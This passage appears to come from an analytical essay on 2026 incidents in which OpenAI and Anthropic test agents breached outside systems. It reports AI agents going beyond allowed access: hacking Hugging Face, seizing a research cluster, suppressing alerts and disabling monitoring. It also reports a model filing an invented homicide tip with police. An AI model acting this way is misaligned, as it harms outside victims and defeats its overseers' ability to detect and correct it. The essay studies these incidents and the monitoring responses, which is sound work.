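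The agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also entered an account at another service and systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI's own customers lost no data and its products kept working, so a subscriber who didn't follow the news would have had no reason to leave.

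OpenAI missed several warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorized channel and the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios reported. In early July the agents' activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team made repairs, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after agents had taken control of one of its research clusters.

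Both of OpenAI's July interventions therefore followed damage to its own systems and came before it knew what its agents had done elsewhere. Harm to outsiders is hard to control partly because the company that could stop it isn't the one harmed.

### What OpenAI changed

Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident happened. It now requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. The monitoring covers the model's reasoning and its actions. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed evidence that the alert was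 false to let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too favorable, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

These measures are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, so a test that uses $1 million of computing needs about $200,000 more. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts estimated the investigation alone used between $4 million and $15 million of computing.

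The monitoring still had gaps in the autumn. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Harm that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. It found that its models had broken into real companies' systems three times. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor that ran the tests, had left the connection open.

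Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. The company found it in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search that large, and that even Anthropic took until August to find the January break-in.

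The review later found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had caused a different kind of harm by submitting an invented witness account through a police tip form on 18 July. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of those pages was a police page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. The model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report of 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes that report, which also describes models exploiting flaws in outside servers and accessing data that its owners charge for.

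Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after its AI sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police department called the delay "unacceptable". The department's system had classified the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it, and the police would probably never have discovered it themselves. In the model, *q* was therefore close to zero until Anthropic checked its logs.

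Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Without a connection, an agent can't file a police report even if it misreads its instructions. But the change applies only to evaluations, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some of the actions happened while Anthropic's staff were using the models for ordinary work.

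### Cause, coverage and duration

The four tests for a return to caution are whether the incident caused the change, whether the safeguard is on by default, whether it reaches existing users and whether it lasts.

The evidence is mixed on whether the incidents made the companies more cautious. OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the incident and because of early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. It would presumably have tightened security for Astra anyway. Anthropic began a large security effort in April, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the July break-ins did not prompt it. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time. But that effort largely overlooked evaluations, so the incidents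 are a more likely cause of the safeguards that Anthropic added there. These include a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test and ends the task.

Both companies made their main internal safeguards mandatory for staff, but people still decide what to do about many alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. The reviewers were experts, but they made the same error as users who approve a dangerous command.

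OpenAI requires monitoring only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar threshold at Anthropic would probably have excluded Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, so monitoring would have missed the false tip. Anthropic's internet switch-off has no capability threshold.

Some of the measures were bound to be short. OpenAI's training pause lasted two weeks. By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted its cybersecurity evaluations under the new rules, along with most of its reinforcement learning. The internet switch-off has no end date, but Anthropic itself will judge when its monitoring is good enough to restore access.

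### Tests and products

Nearly all these changes concern how the companies train and test their own models. The companies can reasonably argue for leaving customers' agents alone because those agents already had protections that the tests lacked. When OpenAI repeated the kind of evaluation involved in the incident, but added ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding program, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's generally available models come with classifiers that block activities such as writing malware, and its new rules for outside testers exempt customers who use those models.

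This argument works better for hacking than for the police tip. Anthropic sells Claude Haiku 4.5 to businesses, and the model was browsing web pages, as customers' agents do every day. A malware filter would not normally block a politely worded form, but auto mode's classifier for overreaching actions might have blocked the tip.

*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledged in October that its training for good behavior was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer. Customers buy agents for those skills. Yet Anthropic is not known to have restricted customers' agents in response, and in the same month it announced auto mode as the default for most of its other apps. This may be because restrictions would interfere more with customers' work than with Anthropic's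 tests. Anthropic can run many tests on saved copies of web pages, but a customer who wants an agent to book a flight needs the live site.

OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for recognizing a broken or impossible task and then asking for clarification or stopping. Customers may eventually notice its agents asking more questions, but only when the agents have run out of legitimate ways to finish a task. It is too early to tell whether the training works. GPT-6.2 Astra did better on Gray Swan's tracker than GPT-6 Astra did in the AI Security Institute's simulations, but the two tests measured different behavior.

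There is little sign that the incidents slowed releases. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI did delay Astra, but it did so because of the model's hacking ability, and Astra had played no part in the break-in. By November the company had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. When OpenAI announced its training pause, its chief executive, Altman, wrote that it still expected "to ship great new models soon" and that the pause would affect releases further in the future. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, exactly a month after it disclosed the police tip. Either company may have released its models later than planned, but neither is known to have published the original dates.

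When Codex users complained about deleted files that July, OpenAI changed the product, whereas after the break-in it made changes in its laboratory. The changes protected each group of victims against a repeat of what had happened to them, but neither incident is known to have led to tighter limits on what agents may do in general.

### Courts, governments and staff

Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November.

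Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He argues that this makes the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community. The claim suits an external cost because it doesn't require any customer to have lost anything. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from the practices he objects to. The liability caps in customers' contracts don't bind a state, so the suit could make *F* very large.

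According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint describes what OpenAI handed over as "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

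OpenAI announced its changes three months before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't have caused them, though the company may have expected legal trouble. Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, and he said that his office had been involved "since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That agreement gives OpenAI more to fear from a state than most agent vendors have.

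Staff can put pressure on a vendor earlier than a court can, because they see problems that outsiders don't and are hard to replace. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several people who had led safety work at OpenAI left around the time of its pause, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. They may not have left in protest. At Anthropic, some senior leaders and many employees signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development.

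On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to control in tests. If the companies are holding back models they could sell, they are giving up a lot of revenue to be cautious. But a company might also keep a model to itself because it is expensive to run or useful for research. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, but neither company committed to doing so.

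Anthropic also pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since OpenAI had never planned to release the model that was mainly responsible. Withholding a model protects the customers who would have used it, but what it does in tests can still harm people outside the company.

### Changed conduct or damage control?

The best evidence that the incidents changed the companies' conduct is that both made sacrifices no customer had demanded. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and accepted a continuing cost for monitoring. Anthropic searched for harm that the victims hadn't noticed and published what it found. If it had cared only about avoiding embarrassment, it could have stopped after the first search, and the false tip would probably have stayed in a spam folder. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's pause a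 positive sign that could guide how laboratories handle later safety concerns.

On the other hand, OpenAI had seen the warning signs for weeks and made its largest changes only after the break-in became public. It later asked Congress to require prompt notice whenever a model gets around security controls. But The Next Web reported that researchers then claimed OpenAI's own agents had used at least ten sites it hadn't disclosed. Anthropic began its review because a rival had been embarrassed. The companies mostly changed the tests that made headlines, and they kept selling agents that need less supervision.

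Both accounts can be true if publicity explains when the companies acted but not how far they went. Both companies rely on their own agents, so they had practical reasons to go beyond damage control. An agent that takes over a research cluster, for example, threatens OpenAI's own work and secrets. Safeguards against such agents would be worthwhile even if no outsider had heard of the incidents.

Competition could still undo the changes. A company whose monitoring adds 20% to its computing costs is at a disadvantage against a rival that skips monitoring, which is the pressure that the racing models describe. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February, before any of these incidents came to light. By the end of August it was calling for a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

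A weaker form of coordination has begun. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Because all six made the same commitment, none loses much ground to the others by keeping it. But the commitments are voluntary, the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

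How much the auditors find will depend on what the companies let them examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate the break-in, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week included the attack on Hugging Face but not the late-May observation or the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they harmed anyone outside the company.
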